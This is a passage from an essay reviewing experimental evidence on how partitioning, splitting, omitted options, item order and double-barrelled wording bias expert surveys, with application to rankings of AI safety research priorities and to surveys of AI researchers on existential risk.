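The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. In another experiment, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant at a company that planned to hire 10 of its 100 applicants. The median estimate of the applicant's chance of an offer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the wording that pointed to the whole group of applicants. In a final experiment, people chose between a sure payment and a riskier bet on a share price. With the two-way wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11%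 with the other wording, a difference that was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test.

Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, found that people solving probability problems often divide the situation into interchangeable cases, cross out the ones the evidence excludes, and count the rest. This method works well for dice but badly when the cases are categories that someone else has drawn up, since those need not be equally likely.

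*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, by Smithson and Segale, reports two experiments in which the partition affected people's judgments even when they gave a range instead of a single number. Both their lower and upper limits depended on the partition, although someone who knows nothing could honestly say that a probability lies anywhere between 0 and 100%, however many possibilities the question mentions.

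### Knowledge and training

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied a setting much closer to an expert survey. Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty, often ask experts to give a probability to every event on a list. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people's answers to such questions leaned toward giving each listed event an equal probability. The same happened when the list divided a quantity's possible values into ranges. Their results suggest that forgotten possibilities, ambiguous categories and assumptions about the list's author can't fully explain the effect.

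Two of the studies showed that people who knew more about the subject leaned less toward equal shares. In another, leading experts in decision analysis also leaned toward equal shares, despite their training in handling probabilities. AI safety researchers, by contrast, usually know the subject well but have little training in giving probabilities. The studies give some reason to expect a smaller effect among these researchers, but not to rule it out, especially for sub-areas outside their own work.

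Learning about a subject also doesn't fix the partition people use when they later make judgments about it. In *Between Ignorance and Truth* (See, Fox and Rottenstreich, 2006), people watched a series of coloured shapes and then judged how likely various colours or shapes were. Their answers fell between the frequencies they had seen and an equal share for each colour or shape. People who were more confident in what they had learned usually leaned less toward equal shares. To have this effect, the number of possibilities needed to be prominent only when people answered, not while they were learning. A researcher who has spent years thinking of evaluations as a single field could therefore still be influenced by a list that divides it into six.

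### A model of the shift

A simple model treats a judged probability as a mixture of what the person believes and an equal share for each item:

judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w ÷ n.

Here n is the number of items and w is the weight on equal shares, which ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the list's length to 1 for someone who relies only on it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) uses a model of this form, with support for the event in place of belief.

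Suppose an expert believes there is a 40% chance that the next major advance will come from evaluations and a 60% chance that it will come from interpretability, and that her w is 0.3. With two items on the list, the equal share is 50%, and she judges the chance for evaluations to be

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% = 43%.

The organisers now split evaluations into three items. There are four items in all, so the three evaluation items have equal shares adding up to 75%. Their judged total is

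0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 75% = 50.5%.

Interpretability gets the remaining 49.5%, so evaluations have overtaken it, although the expert's underlying belief is the same. The result depends on how strongly she leans toward equal shares:

| Weight on equal shares | Evaluations as one of two items | Evaluations as three of four items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 43.5% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 50.5% |
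| 0.5 | 45% | 57.5% |

Evaluations overtake interpretability only if w is above about 0.29, so the expert in the example is just past the point where the order changes. With w at 0.3, evaluations could never get more than 58% in total, however many items the organisers split them into. Splitting can easily reverse the order of two areas that are nearly level, but it can't lift a very unpromising area to the top unless the experts know little.

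The reversal appears only when someone adds the three items together, since they average less than 17% each.

The weight itself may depend on the list. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), a theory of how people form many kinds of judgment, assumes that people draw examples from memory or imagination and combine them with a prior that favours no item. The prior is like a few imaginary examples added for each item. Suppose an expert thinks of ten real examples of promising work, four of them in evaluations, and adds one imaginary example per item. On the two-item list, she would put evaluations at 5 out of 12, or 42%. On the four-item list, which splits evaluations into three items, she would put them at 7 out of 14, or 50%. With forty real examples in the same proportions, the figures would be about 40% and 43%.

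On this account, knowledge reduces the effect because real examples outnumber imaginary ones, and a longer list increases it because each item adds another imaginary example. A weight estimated from a list of four events may therefore be too low for a list of 105.

A tendency to give every branch an equal share can't fully explain the fault-tree results. If people had known nothing about cars and divided the total equally, "all other problems" and the three removed branches would have had four sevenths of it on the full tree, or 57%. On a short tree, "all other problems" would have had a quarter, a fall of 32 percentage points. The actual falls were 33 and 38 points, even though people plainly did not give every branch the same share. At least some of the effect must have come from another source, such as people forgetting the missing causes or assigning them to other branches. Leaving an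 area off a list may therefore distort judgments more than splitting or merging it would.

Analysts can also use the model to estimate the bias in a particular set of answers and try to remove it. Prava and colleagues (2016) did this with two datasets in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*.

### The 2025 replication

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments, which were small, with between 42 and 144 people in each. The new study recruited 603 Americans online, and reviewers approved its plan before the data were collected. Each participant answered the questions from all four experiments, with either the two-way or the many-way wording throughout.

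The table gives the average answers to the five probability questions. The last column gives the difference between the two averages divided by the difference between the two equal shares. This is the weight w at which the linear model would produce the result if everyone had thought of the possibilities suggested by the wording they saw.

| Event | Two-way wording | Many-way wording | Implied w |
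|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.15 |
| A named team wins the lacrosse title | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.08 |
| A named share rises most | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.47 |
| The applicant gets the job | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.31 |

Both weather questions and the job question showed clear effects in the expected direction. The lacrosse result was weak, since only one of the two main statistical tests showed a difference. Neither the share price question nor the bet on a share price showed a reliable difference. With the two-way wording, 21% of people accepted the bet, compared with 24% with the other wording.

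Ding and Feldman compared eleven effect sizes with the originals. One was consistent with the 2003 result, seven were smaller and three showed no effect. One of the seven smaller effects, for the average lacrosse estimates, has a margin of error that includes zero, so by the paper's definition it should count as no effect. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four experiments met their main criterion. They had not said in advance how to count an experiment with three questions, and decided afterwards that two successes out of three were enough. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

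"Smaller" here means smaller relative to how much people's answers varied. On the weekday question, the wording moved the average answer by 11 percentage points in 2003 and by 10 in the replication, but the standardised effect fell by almost half, from 0.87 to 0.48, because the new participants gave more varied answers. The 10-point shift is the more useful figure for judging how far a list can move an average.

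The failure of the share price questions is harder to interpret. Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgments may work differently. The original experiment with the bet also paid some participants according to their choices, and the replication did not. Or the wording may not have changed how people divided up the possibilities. The share was one of 30 in a well-known index, and about 41% of each group gave a probability within five percentage points of 1 in 30. If people given the two-way wording were already thinking of 30 shares, the experiment could hardly show what happens when people think of two possibilities.

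A survey's list reduces that problem. Fox and Rottenstreich's wordings only suggest a partition, which participants can ignore, but an expert who has to enter a number beside every item can't so easily ignore how many items there are. The weights in the table could therefore be too low for an explicit list. However, they come from members of the public, most of whom knew little about the questions, so experts' weights should be lower.

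### From probabilities to research areas

Few research surveys ask which area will produce the next major advance, but those that ask experts to divide a budget or 100 points have a fixed total, like most of the probability experiments. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) argue in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* that a similar bias toward even division affects how people distribute money, choices and beliefs.

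The linear model makes no prediction about separate ratings, because they have no fixed total and therefore no equal share to be biased toward. An expert with no opinion might give 25% to each of four rival possibilities and 10% to each of ten. The same expert might rate the importance of four research areas as 3 each on a scale from 1 to 5, and would have no reason to give lower ratings if there were ten.

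Unpacking could still affect ratings. Naming three uses of interpretability might remind an expert of reasons to value the area, while naming a minor use might make it seem trivial. The experiments on deaths and diagnoses make both effects plausible but measured neither. Participants in those experiments judged the probability of events, so the researchers could compare the probability of a whole with the sum of its parts. If experts rate three kinds of evaluation at 4.2, 3.9 and 3.5, those ratings have no meaningful sum to compare with their rating of evaluations as a whole.

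## Experiments on importance weights and on dividing a budget

Priority surveys ask how much each research area matters or how much money it should get, and seldom ask for probabilities. Decision analysts and psychologists have tested both importance and budget questions, mostly in fields far from AI, and some of the shifts they found are much larger than those in the probability experiments.

### Splitting an objective in a value tree

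To compare options that are good in different ways, decision analysts often draw a *value tree*, a diagram that divides the broad objectives of a decision into narrower attributes. Pöyhönen gives the example of a tree for judging traffic plans in Helsinki. It has three objectives (personal service, the environment, and social and economic effects) and ten attributes below them, including travelling time and pollution. People give each attribute a weight, and the value of a plan is

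value = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where v₁ is the plan's score on the first attribute, from 0 to 1, and w₁ is the weight of that attribute. The weights add up to 1. Each one expresses how much it matters to move from the worst level of an attribute to the best. The weight of an objective is the sum of the weights below it, so dividing an objective into more attributes should leave its total unchanged.

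In practice, when an objective is split into more attributes, their total weight usually rises, which is called the splitting bias. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) used trees with three objectives and varied the number of attributes from three to six. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat smaller when the analysts inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options than when they asked about each attribute directly. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an objective makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

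Borcherding and von Winterfeldt reported a splitting bias in the same year. Pöyhönen points out that these early experiments all used students, who had no stake in the decision and had not helped draw up the tree.

Jacobi and Hobbs asked employees of an electric utility to weight the environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding an electricity system. Each employee used two methods. In the hierarchical method, people weight the items within one branch of the attribute tree at a time, and the analyst multiplies the weights down the branches. In the nonhierarchical method, they weight all the lowest-level attributes at once. The results supported the idea that people start from equal weights and adjust too little, even when they work in the relevant industry.

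Experts start from different equal shares depending on whether they weight all items at once or weight the top-level categories first. If a list has one item for interpretability and three for evaluations, and experts weight all four at once, the equal share for evaluations is 75%. If they first weigh interpretability against evaluations as a whole, it is 50%, and each kind of evaluation then starts at about 17%. A two-stage survey therefore stops an area from gaining weight by being split into more items. It also makes the choice of top-level categories more important, because an item alone in its category starts with three times the share of an item in a category of three.

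### Averages and individuals

A group's average can show a bias that some of its members don't have. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) argue in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that the early experiments relied too heavily on averages, which tend toward even weights. If one expert splits 100 points 80–20 in favour of interpretability and another splits them 20–80, the average is 50–50, which neither expert believes.

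Pöyhönen illustrates the problem with a tree in which one objective had two attributes and the other had four. On average, the group gave the second objective about half the weight when judging it as a whole, but it got 64% when the analyst added up the weights of its four attributes. One member of the group was almost perfectly consistent, giving it 77% as a whole and 79% as the sum of its parts.

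The objection matters less for a ranking, because the organisers publish averages and a biased average will distort the ranking whichever experts caused the bias. It matters more for corrections, because a formula that removes the average bias from everyone's answers would introduce an error into the answers of consistent experts.

Individuals also show biases, though not always the expected one. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) examined each person's weights in an experiment. They found that dividing an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it, and could also change the order of the attributes.

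Their explanation has two parts. First, people pick numbers that mainly express an order, even when they are asked how much more one attribute matters than another. Second, the analyst scales the numbers to add up to one, so adding a number changes all the weights.

The weights also depend on whether the method tells people to start from the least or the most important attribute. Pöyhönen describes a person who scores four attributes at 10, 20, 40 and 70 when the least important must get 10. When the most important must get 100, the same person might use 70, 80, 90 and 100. The top attribute gets 50% of the weight in the first case and 29% in the second.

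Putting the items in order and assigning numbers in steps of ten, whatever the instructions, is enough to move a split area up or down. For example, an expert with this habit might think that evaluations matter slightly more than interpretability, but that interpretability matters more than any one of the three kinds of evaluation.

| Instruction | Evaluations as one item | Evaluations as three items |
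|---|---|---|
| Give the least important item 10 | 20 out of 30 points (67%) | 60 out of 100 points (60%) |
| Give the most important item 100 | 100 out of 190 points (53%) | 240 out of 340 points (71%) |

Splitting evaluations lowers their weight under the first instruction and raises it under the second, although the expert's opinions don't change. The analyst mistakenly reads her numbers as amounts when they only show an order.

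An internet experiment in Pöyhönen's dissertation suggests that people use a verbal scale in much the same way whatever numbers its phrases stand for. The phrase "strongly more important" stood for a ratio of 5 on one scale and 2.33 on another, but people chose it about equally often, 22% of the time on the first scale and 18% on the second. The results of any survey that converts verbal labels into numbers and then calculates with them may therefore depend on which numbers it assigns.

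By 1998 Pöyhönen had seen no reports of such biases in real applications of value trees, but she also noted that practitioners do not check for them. An analyst working with the decision maker can point out inconsistencies and ask again. Surveys normally give experts no such help, and Pöyhönen notes that the experiments resemble surveys in this respect, because people answered on paper and went home.

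### Evaluations with no fixed total

Normalisation can't explain a change in answers that don't have to add up to a fixed total. Van Boven and Epley (2003), in *The unpacking effect in evaluative judgments*, asked people how severely an oil refinery should be punished for its pollution. One description said that the pollution had increased all kinds of respiratory disease. The other covered the same diseases but named asthma, lung cancer and throat cancer first. People who read the longer description wanted a harsher punishment.

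An importance rating is more like this judgment than like a probability, because the expert reads a description and decides how strongly to react. A survey item that mentions bioterrorism and cyberattacks could get a higher rating than one that says only "dangerous capabilities", even if both cover the same research.

Extra detail can also lower an evaluation, because people sometimes average the parts of a thing when they should add them up. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz found this with bundles of music, hotel advertisements and scholarships, according to *Too much information* (2012), a news report on their study. People judged a package that combined something very attractive with something mildly attractive to be worth less than the very attractive part alone.

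*Less-is-better effect*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a similar result from a 1998 study by Hsee. One dinnerware set had 40 pieces, nine of them broken, and another had 24, all intact. The larger set was better because it had 31 intact pieces, but people who saw only the smaller set offered more than people who saw only the larger one. People who saw both offered more for the larger set.

An expert who averages in this way would lower the rating of an area worth a 5 if its description also mentioned a part worth a 3. This would be a mistake, because solving the whole area does at least as much good as solving its best part. Like the people who saw only one set of dinnerware, experts who rate a broad area without seeing its parts listed beside it have nothing to alert them to the error.

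Unpacking and averaging can thus move a rating in opposite directions. Severe diseases strengthened the case against the refinery, but broken plates weakened the case for the larger set. This fits Sloman and colleagues' finding that weak examples lower a judged probability. To predict the effect of a longer description, a survey designer needs to know what experts think of the examples in it.

### Dividing money

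Asking experts to divide a budget comes closer to a funder's decision than asking them for importance weights, and some surveys have asked AI safety leaders to do this. The best-known experiments on dividing a budget are in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005). In one of its six studies, graduate students divided a university's financial aid among families in six income brackets. For half of the students, five brackets covered incomes up to $75,000 and the sixth covered all higher incomes. For the other half, one bracket covered incomes up to $75,000 and five covered the higher incomes. The students were told that the brackets were arbitrary and that they could leave any bracket without aid.

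Students who saw five low brackets gave 95.9% of the money to families with incomes up to $75,000, compared with 47.7% among students who saw one low bracket.

In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated the study with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where students had recently protested against a change in admissions policy involving financial aid. The columns below show the average answers of two separate groups.

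| Position | Five low brackets | Share of aid | Five high brackets | Share of aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | Up to $15,000 | 32.6% | Up to $75,000 | 49.4% |
| Second | $15,000–30,000 | 22.6% | $75,000–85,000 | 22.5% |
| Third | $30,000–45,000 | 17.5% | $85,000–100,000 | 13.7% |
| Fourth | $45,000–60,000 | 13.2% | $100,000–120,000 | 7.5% |
| Fifth | $60,000–75,000 | 8.8% | $120,000–145,000 | 4.7% |
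| Richest | Over $75,000 | 5.3% | Over $145,000 | 2.2% |

Families with incomes above $75,000 got 5.3% of the aid on one list and 50.6% on the other, even though almost everyone agreed that poorer families should get more.

A pull toward equal shares does not seem to fully explain the averages in the table. Under the linear model from the probability experiments, it could produce them only if people believed that families below $75,000 deserved more than 100% of the aid. People seem to have given each income bracket less than the one below it, regardless of where the brackets were divided. This closely resembles the rank-order habit behind the splitting bias. The effect may be unusually large here because income gives the brackets an obvious order, which research areas lack.

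Xing and colleagues then tried to weaken the effect by showing 98 people both sets of brackets side by side. The last digit of each person's student number determined which set they used, so everyone could see that the division was arbitrary. The shares for families up to $75,000 were 93.0% and 51.7%. This gap of 41 percentage points, compared with 45 in the earlier experiment, was too small a change to be reliable. Telling experts that their list is one of many possible lists would therefore probably not be enough to remove the effect.

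Another study by Fox and colleagues asked people to divide donations among five charities, one international and four local. People who saw the five as separate options gave the international charity 21% on average. When the four local charities were grouped under a single "local" heading, it got 55%. These figures are close to the 20% and 50% that equal splits would give, which suggests that most people had no strong preference. People in the second group first divided 100% between international and local causes, then another 100% among the local ones. A reviewer of a plan to replicate the study gave another possible explanation in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), which is that some people may have misunderstood how these two steps fitted together. People taking two-stage budget surveys could make the same mistake.

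Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, ran a replication online with 607 Americans. Both effects appeared again but were smaller. The difference between the two financial aid groups fell from 3.5 standard deviations to 2.1, and the difference between the charity groups fell from 1.3 to 0.4. Part of the decline may reflect changes in the task. The original participants judged financial aid at their own university, which many people online would know little about, and the replication plan replaced the local charities with national ones.

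In one of the original studies, Fox and colleagues reported that the way candies were distributed across bowls affected which ones people took. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) found no clear sign of this in three experiments with 300 people. Physical arrangement alone may be too weak a hint, or people may know well enough which candy they like. This failure to replicate is weak evidence about surveys, in which experts must enter an amount beside each item.

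### Long lists and real budgets

Spreading money across research areas can be sensible because the first million dollars in an area often achieves more than the tenth, and because a funder may be unsure which area will succeed. Both reasons concern the research itself, so they don't justify spending more on evaluations just because someone listed them as five separate items.

Retirement savings offer evidence from real money. *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans* (Benartzi and Thaler, 2001) found that some employees divide their contributions equally among the funds in their plan. Employees also invested more in stocks when a larger share of the available funds were stock funds.

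*Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* (Huberman and Jiang, 2006) challenged the second finding, using records of more than half a million savers. Most savers used only three or four funds, however many their plan offered, and the proportion of stock funds on offer had little effect on how much they put into stocks. But savers tended to divide their money evenly among the funds they chose.

If experts behave the same way, each expert given a budget survey with a hundred items will pick a handful and divide the money among those, rather than give all hundred nearly equal shares. Splitting an area into several items could still increase its funding by giving it more chances to be picked, but the retirement records suggest that when people pick a few options, the mix they choose need not match the mix on the list.

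Companies face a similar problem when they divide capital among their divisions. They often take money from successful divisions to support weak ones, and economists have usually blamed conflicts of interest between headquarters and division heads. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, propose that a tendency to divide money evenly is also responsible. In company records, allocations leaned toward equal shares for the business units into which each firm was organised.

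The records alone can't rule out office politics, so Bardolet and colleagues also ran two experiments in which experienced managers divided capital within a hypothetical firm. The managers had no colleagues to please or fear, but their allocations still varied with how the firm was split into divisions and subdivisions. Of all the budget experiments, these are probably the closest to research funding, because the participants were used to making such decisions. However, they did not know the firm, whereas an AI safety researcher taking a survey already has years of opinions about the field.

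### Choosing one item from a grouped menu

Grouping has a large effect even when people may choose only one item and so can't divide anything evenly among the groups. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, offered people a donation to one of six charities, three for animals and three for the environment. One menu listed each animal charity on its own line and put the environmental ones together on a fourth line, which named all three and let people choose any of them. The other menu did the reverse. People chose an animal charity 85% of the time from the first menu and 53% of the time from the second. Some of them won a real donation.

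Across seven studies, listing a group's options separately raised the share of people who chose from that group by 28 percentage points on average. Each comparison also listed the other group in less detail, so splitting a single area on a survey's list would presumably have a smaller effect.

One possible cause is that people think more about options that have their own lines. If so, listing unpleasant options separately should make people less likely to choose them. Tannenbaum and his co-authors tested this with household chores and found the opposite. People chose an indoor chore 82% of the time when the menu listed the indoor chores separately and 44% of the time when it grouped them.

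Further studies supported a different explanation, that people treat a menu as evidence of what others choose. Participants estimated that options with their own lines were more popular, and tended to choose the options they thought were popular. When they estimated the popularity of each group before seeing the menu, the effect fell from 41 points to 29. Benartzi and Thaler had similarly proposed that employees who know little about finance may trust their employer to have put together a sensible set of pension funds.

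An AI safety expert could draw the same inference from a list with six entries for evaluations and one for interpretability. The inference might be reasonable, because organisers often build their lists from other experts' suggestions, and an area with many entries may be one in which many people see work to do. But the survey results would then reflect the organisers' view of the field as if it were the respondents' own, and a reader would count the same opinions twice.

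This effect works against vote splitting. In the earlier example with 100 experts, the 40 votes for evaluations divided into 20 and 20, so interpretability won with 35, and robustness had 25. The split may also draw votes to evaluations from the other two areas. If those areas lose votes in proportion to their size, and the two halves of evaluations share all their votes equally, each half overtakes interpretability once evaluations has gained about 14 votes in total. A shift of 28 points would be more than enough. With a shift of 10, interpretability would still win, even though half of the experts had chosen some kind of evaluation.

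### How much expertise protects

Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues (2015) tested grouped menus on practising physicians in *Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set*. The physicians chose treatments for patients described in short case histories. Medical guidelines recommended the milder options in these cases, such as over-the-counter drugs instead of antibiotics for a respiratory infection. Physicians followed the guidelines less often, by an average of 11 percentage points, when the menu listed the stronger treatments one by one.

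The physicians' shift of 11 points is well below the 28 points for members of the public, but the comparison is rough because the two groups faced different questions. The smaller shift is also not very reassuring for rankings of research priorities, because physicians can look up the right answer in medical guidelines and nothing comparable exists for research priorities.

The most direct evidence that knowledge reduces the effect of grouping comes from Fox and colleagues, who had people choose wines from a grouped menu. The grouping had less influence on people with more experience of wine. In Li's replication, the grouping had about as much influence as before, but experience made no difference. The reviewer for Peer Community In had already criticised the use of bottles consumed to measure expertise and the exclusion from the original analysis of people who had chosen certain combinations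 of wines. Drinking a lot of wine may not teach people to tell wines apart, so the failure to replicate the effect of experience weakens this study more than the general idea.

Firm opinions may reduce this effect more than experience does. In the last of their six studies, Fox and colleagues found a smaller effect among people whose preferences were stronger or came to mind more easily. Personal involvement alone did not reduce the effect at Wesleyan. Students who received financial aid gave slightly more to poorer families than other students did, but the choice of brackets changed their answers just as much.

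AI safety researchers should be better placed than most of these participants to judge the areas they work on. The managers divided an imaginary firm's budget and the physicians treated hypothetical patients, while a researcher who has worked on interpretability for years has probably already decided how much it deserves. The same researcher may have no settled view about a narrow topic in another part of the field, and longer survey lists contain more such topics. The list is therefore likely to influence rankings of the topics experts know least about more than rankings of large, familiar areas.

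### When experts rate items one at a time

Separate ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so neither even division nor normalisation can distort them. The large shifts in the financial aid experiments therefore can't serve as estimates for a survey that uses separate ratings. The other experiments don't provide a good estimate either, because none compared ratings of a whole research area, or anything much like one, with ratings of its parts on a longer list.

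Wording can still affect ratings, since the oil refinery study shows that a more detailed description can change a judgment even when there is no fixed total. The length of the list could matter too. Experts might take six items on evaluations as a sign that their colleagues value the area, and could raise all six ratings without lowering those of any other area. This increase would be hard to detect, because experts who valued the area themselves would also rate all six items highly.

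Experts who rate each item separately can also act as if they had a fixed number of top scores to give, even though the scale's designers never intended a limit. Many people feel that they should use the whole scale, and an expert might reserve the top score for her five favourite items. If the organisers then split evaluations research into several strong items, she will give some of them top scores that would otherwise have gone to interpretability or robustness.

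## Survey experiments on labels, omitted options and order

Pollsters have long used split-sample experiments to test their questions. *Response alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1991) noted that the choice and order of answer options had long been known to be able to change a survey's results greatly, though the reasons were still poorly understood. Most of the classic experiments involved members of the public, but a few more recent ones involved AI researchers.

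### Options missing from the list

The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When the options included "to think for themselves", 61.5% chose it. When people had to come up with their own answer, 4.6% gave that one. Others may have meant much the same thing in different words, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

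In 1987 Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked one group an open question about the most important problem facing the United States. They showed another group four problems chosen because people rarely mention them (the quality of public schools, pollution, legalized abortion and the energy shortage) and invited them to pick one or name a different problem. The four problems together received 2.4% of the answers to the open question and 60% when they were on the list. Public schools alone rose from about 1% to 32%, enough to make them look like the country's leading concern. The share of people naming any other problem fell from 93% to 39%.

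A research area that few experts would have thought of could therefore do well in a survey because the organisers listed it, and a popular area could do badly because they left it out. Adding an "other" box only partly prevents this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,345 AI researchers rated how concerned people should be about eleven scenarios, such as the spread of false information. Only 115 (9%) added a scenario of their own. The list may have covered what most of the others cared about, or they may not have bothered to add anything. An added item also has little chance in a ranking by average score, because only the person who wrote it has rated it.

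Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found that answers to open questions do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. Schuman and Presser found no strong evidence that open questions were better than closed ones, according to a passage quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*. They still thought that abandoning open questions would be a serious mistake, partly because new kinds of answer can emerge when events move fast. That is a good reason to keep asking open questions about AI safety, where a list of research areas can go out of date within a year or two.

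### Sorting the answers to an open question

The results of an open question depend on how researchers sort the answers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers conducted in the summer of 2024. Of these, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

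The paper's headline result is that only 3% of researchers (3.4% before rounding) worried most about existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. But the team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One researcher whose answer was placed in the safety category warned that artificial general intelligence was coming and that people were not ready for it.

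Merging all five categories would give a total between 4% and 12%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one of them. At 12%, the merged category would be larger than malicious use, which was the largest category on the original list at 10.6%.

Merging only these categories would be unfair, however. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. If both groups of categories are merged, worries about how people use AI still come well ahead. The finding that most AI researchers have other main worries is therefore solid, but the 3% figure depends heavily on how the team defined the categories.

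The same survey included a list of possible harms. Tech Brew (2025), a news outlet, reported that 77% of researchers selected misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. In the open answers, 8.8% mentioned misinformation, 4.0% privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. Much of this gap arose because people could tick several harms but were asked to name only one worry. Some open answers about cybercrime were probably also counted as malicious use instead. For these reasons, the comparison is much weaker evidence about lists than the experiment by Schuman and Scott, in which both groups named a single problem.

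### Order in a long list

In the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, people chose their top three from a card showing Melvin Kohn's list of 13 desirable qualities in a child. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, compared 905 people who saw the usual order with 446 who saw the reverse. The table covers the three qualities at each end of the list.

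| Quality | Chosen when near the top | Chosen when near the bottom | Rank in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 26.4% | 10.1% | 5th, 11th |
| Tries hard to succeed | 19.1% | 14.6% | 7th, 8th |
| Is honest | 65.7% | 48.4% | 1st, 1st |
| Is considerate of others | 39.5% | 24.9% | 3rd, 6th |
| Is interested in how and why things happen | 24.9% | 17.9% | 6th, 8th |
| Is a good student | 16.4% | 6.5% | 7th, 12th |

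All six qualities did better when listed near the top. Honesty was popular enough to come first either way, but good manners fell six places when listed lower. The order made almost no difference when people then chose the three *least* important qualities. By then they knew the list better and had fewer options left to consider.

Krosnick and Alwin had predicted this pattern. When people read a list, they give the early options more thought and may judge later ones against them. Some people also stop once they have found enough acceptable answers. If an interviewer reads the options aloud, the last ones should have the advantage instead, because people have more time to think about them.

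People were not assigned to the two orders purely at random, and those who saw the usual order were better educated. Since the order effect was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, the researchers think this imbalance probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Among people with some college education and larger vocabularies, only one of the six qualities in the table showed a clear effect.

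AI safety experts should therefore be less susceptible to order effects than the average respondent. But the theory predicts the largest effects when a list is long and many of its options seem about equally good, as is the case with many lists of research areas. A fixed order could also increase the effect of splitting. If the organisers divide evaluations into six items and put them all at the top, all six benefit from an early position.

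Participants in the experiment picked favourites, so it does not show how order affects ratings of individual items. An expert who rates a hundred items might tire or start using the scale differently, and either change could raise or lower the later scores.

### Neighbouring questions

People's answers can also depend on what they have just been asked. In another experiment, Schuman and Presser asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. About 61% of people said yes when this question came first, compared with 48% when it followed a question about abortion in cases where the baby is likely to have a serious defect. One explanation is that wanting no more children seemed a less compelling reason when compared with a serious defect. An expert who has just rated an especially urgent research area might rate the next one lower for the same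 reason.

The numbers in a question can have a far larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples. The result is more relevant to surveys that ask for small probabilities than to those that use ratings from 1 to 5, which can't shift that far. AI researchers may also be less easily swayed than the public.

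### Two things in one item

A *double-barrelled* item asks about two things but allows only one answer. If a list contains "interpretability and evaluations", an expert who would give interpretability a 5 and evaluations a 2 cannot report both ratings. She might rate the area she knows better or choose a rating in between, and the organisers could not tell which she had done.

Double-barrelled questions cause less trouble when they ask for probabilities, since it makes sense to ask for the chance that either of two things will happen. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer of 10% is consistent, but it does not show whether the researcher was more worried about extinction or about a future in which people survive but have lost control.

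The researchers gave each respondent one of three versions of this question, chosen at random.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. It was higher by about 3 percentage points on average, roughly 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The smaller 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for the second probability and 15.7% for the first.

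Support theory can explain this result, because naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. The result is also some of the best evidence that such effects also occur when AI researchers judge their own field.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey at the research group AI Impacts, draws a more reassuring conclusion in the group's *FAQ* about the survey's methods. She points out that every version produced a median of at least 5%. Her conclusion is sound, since a small shift matters little to someone who wants to know whether researchers take the risk seriously, but the same shift could easily change the order of two research areas with nearly equal scores.

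### Two descriptions of nearly the same milestone

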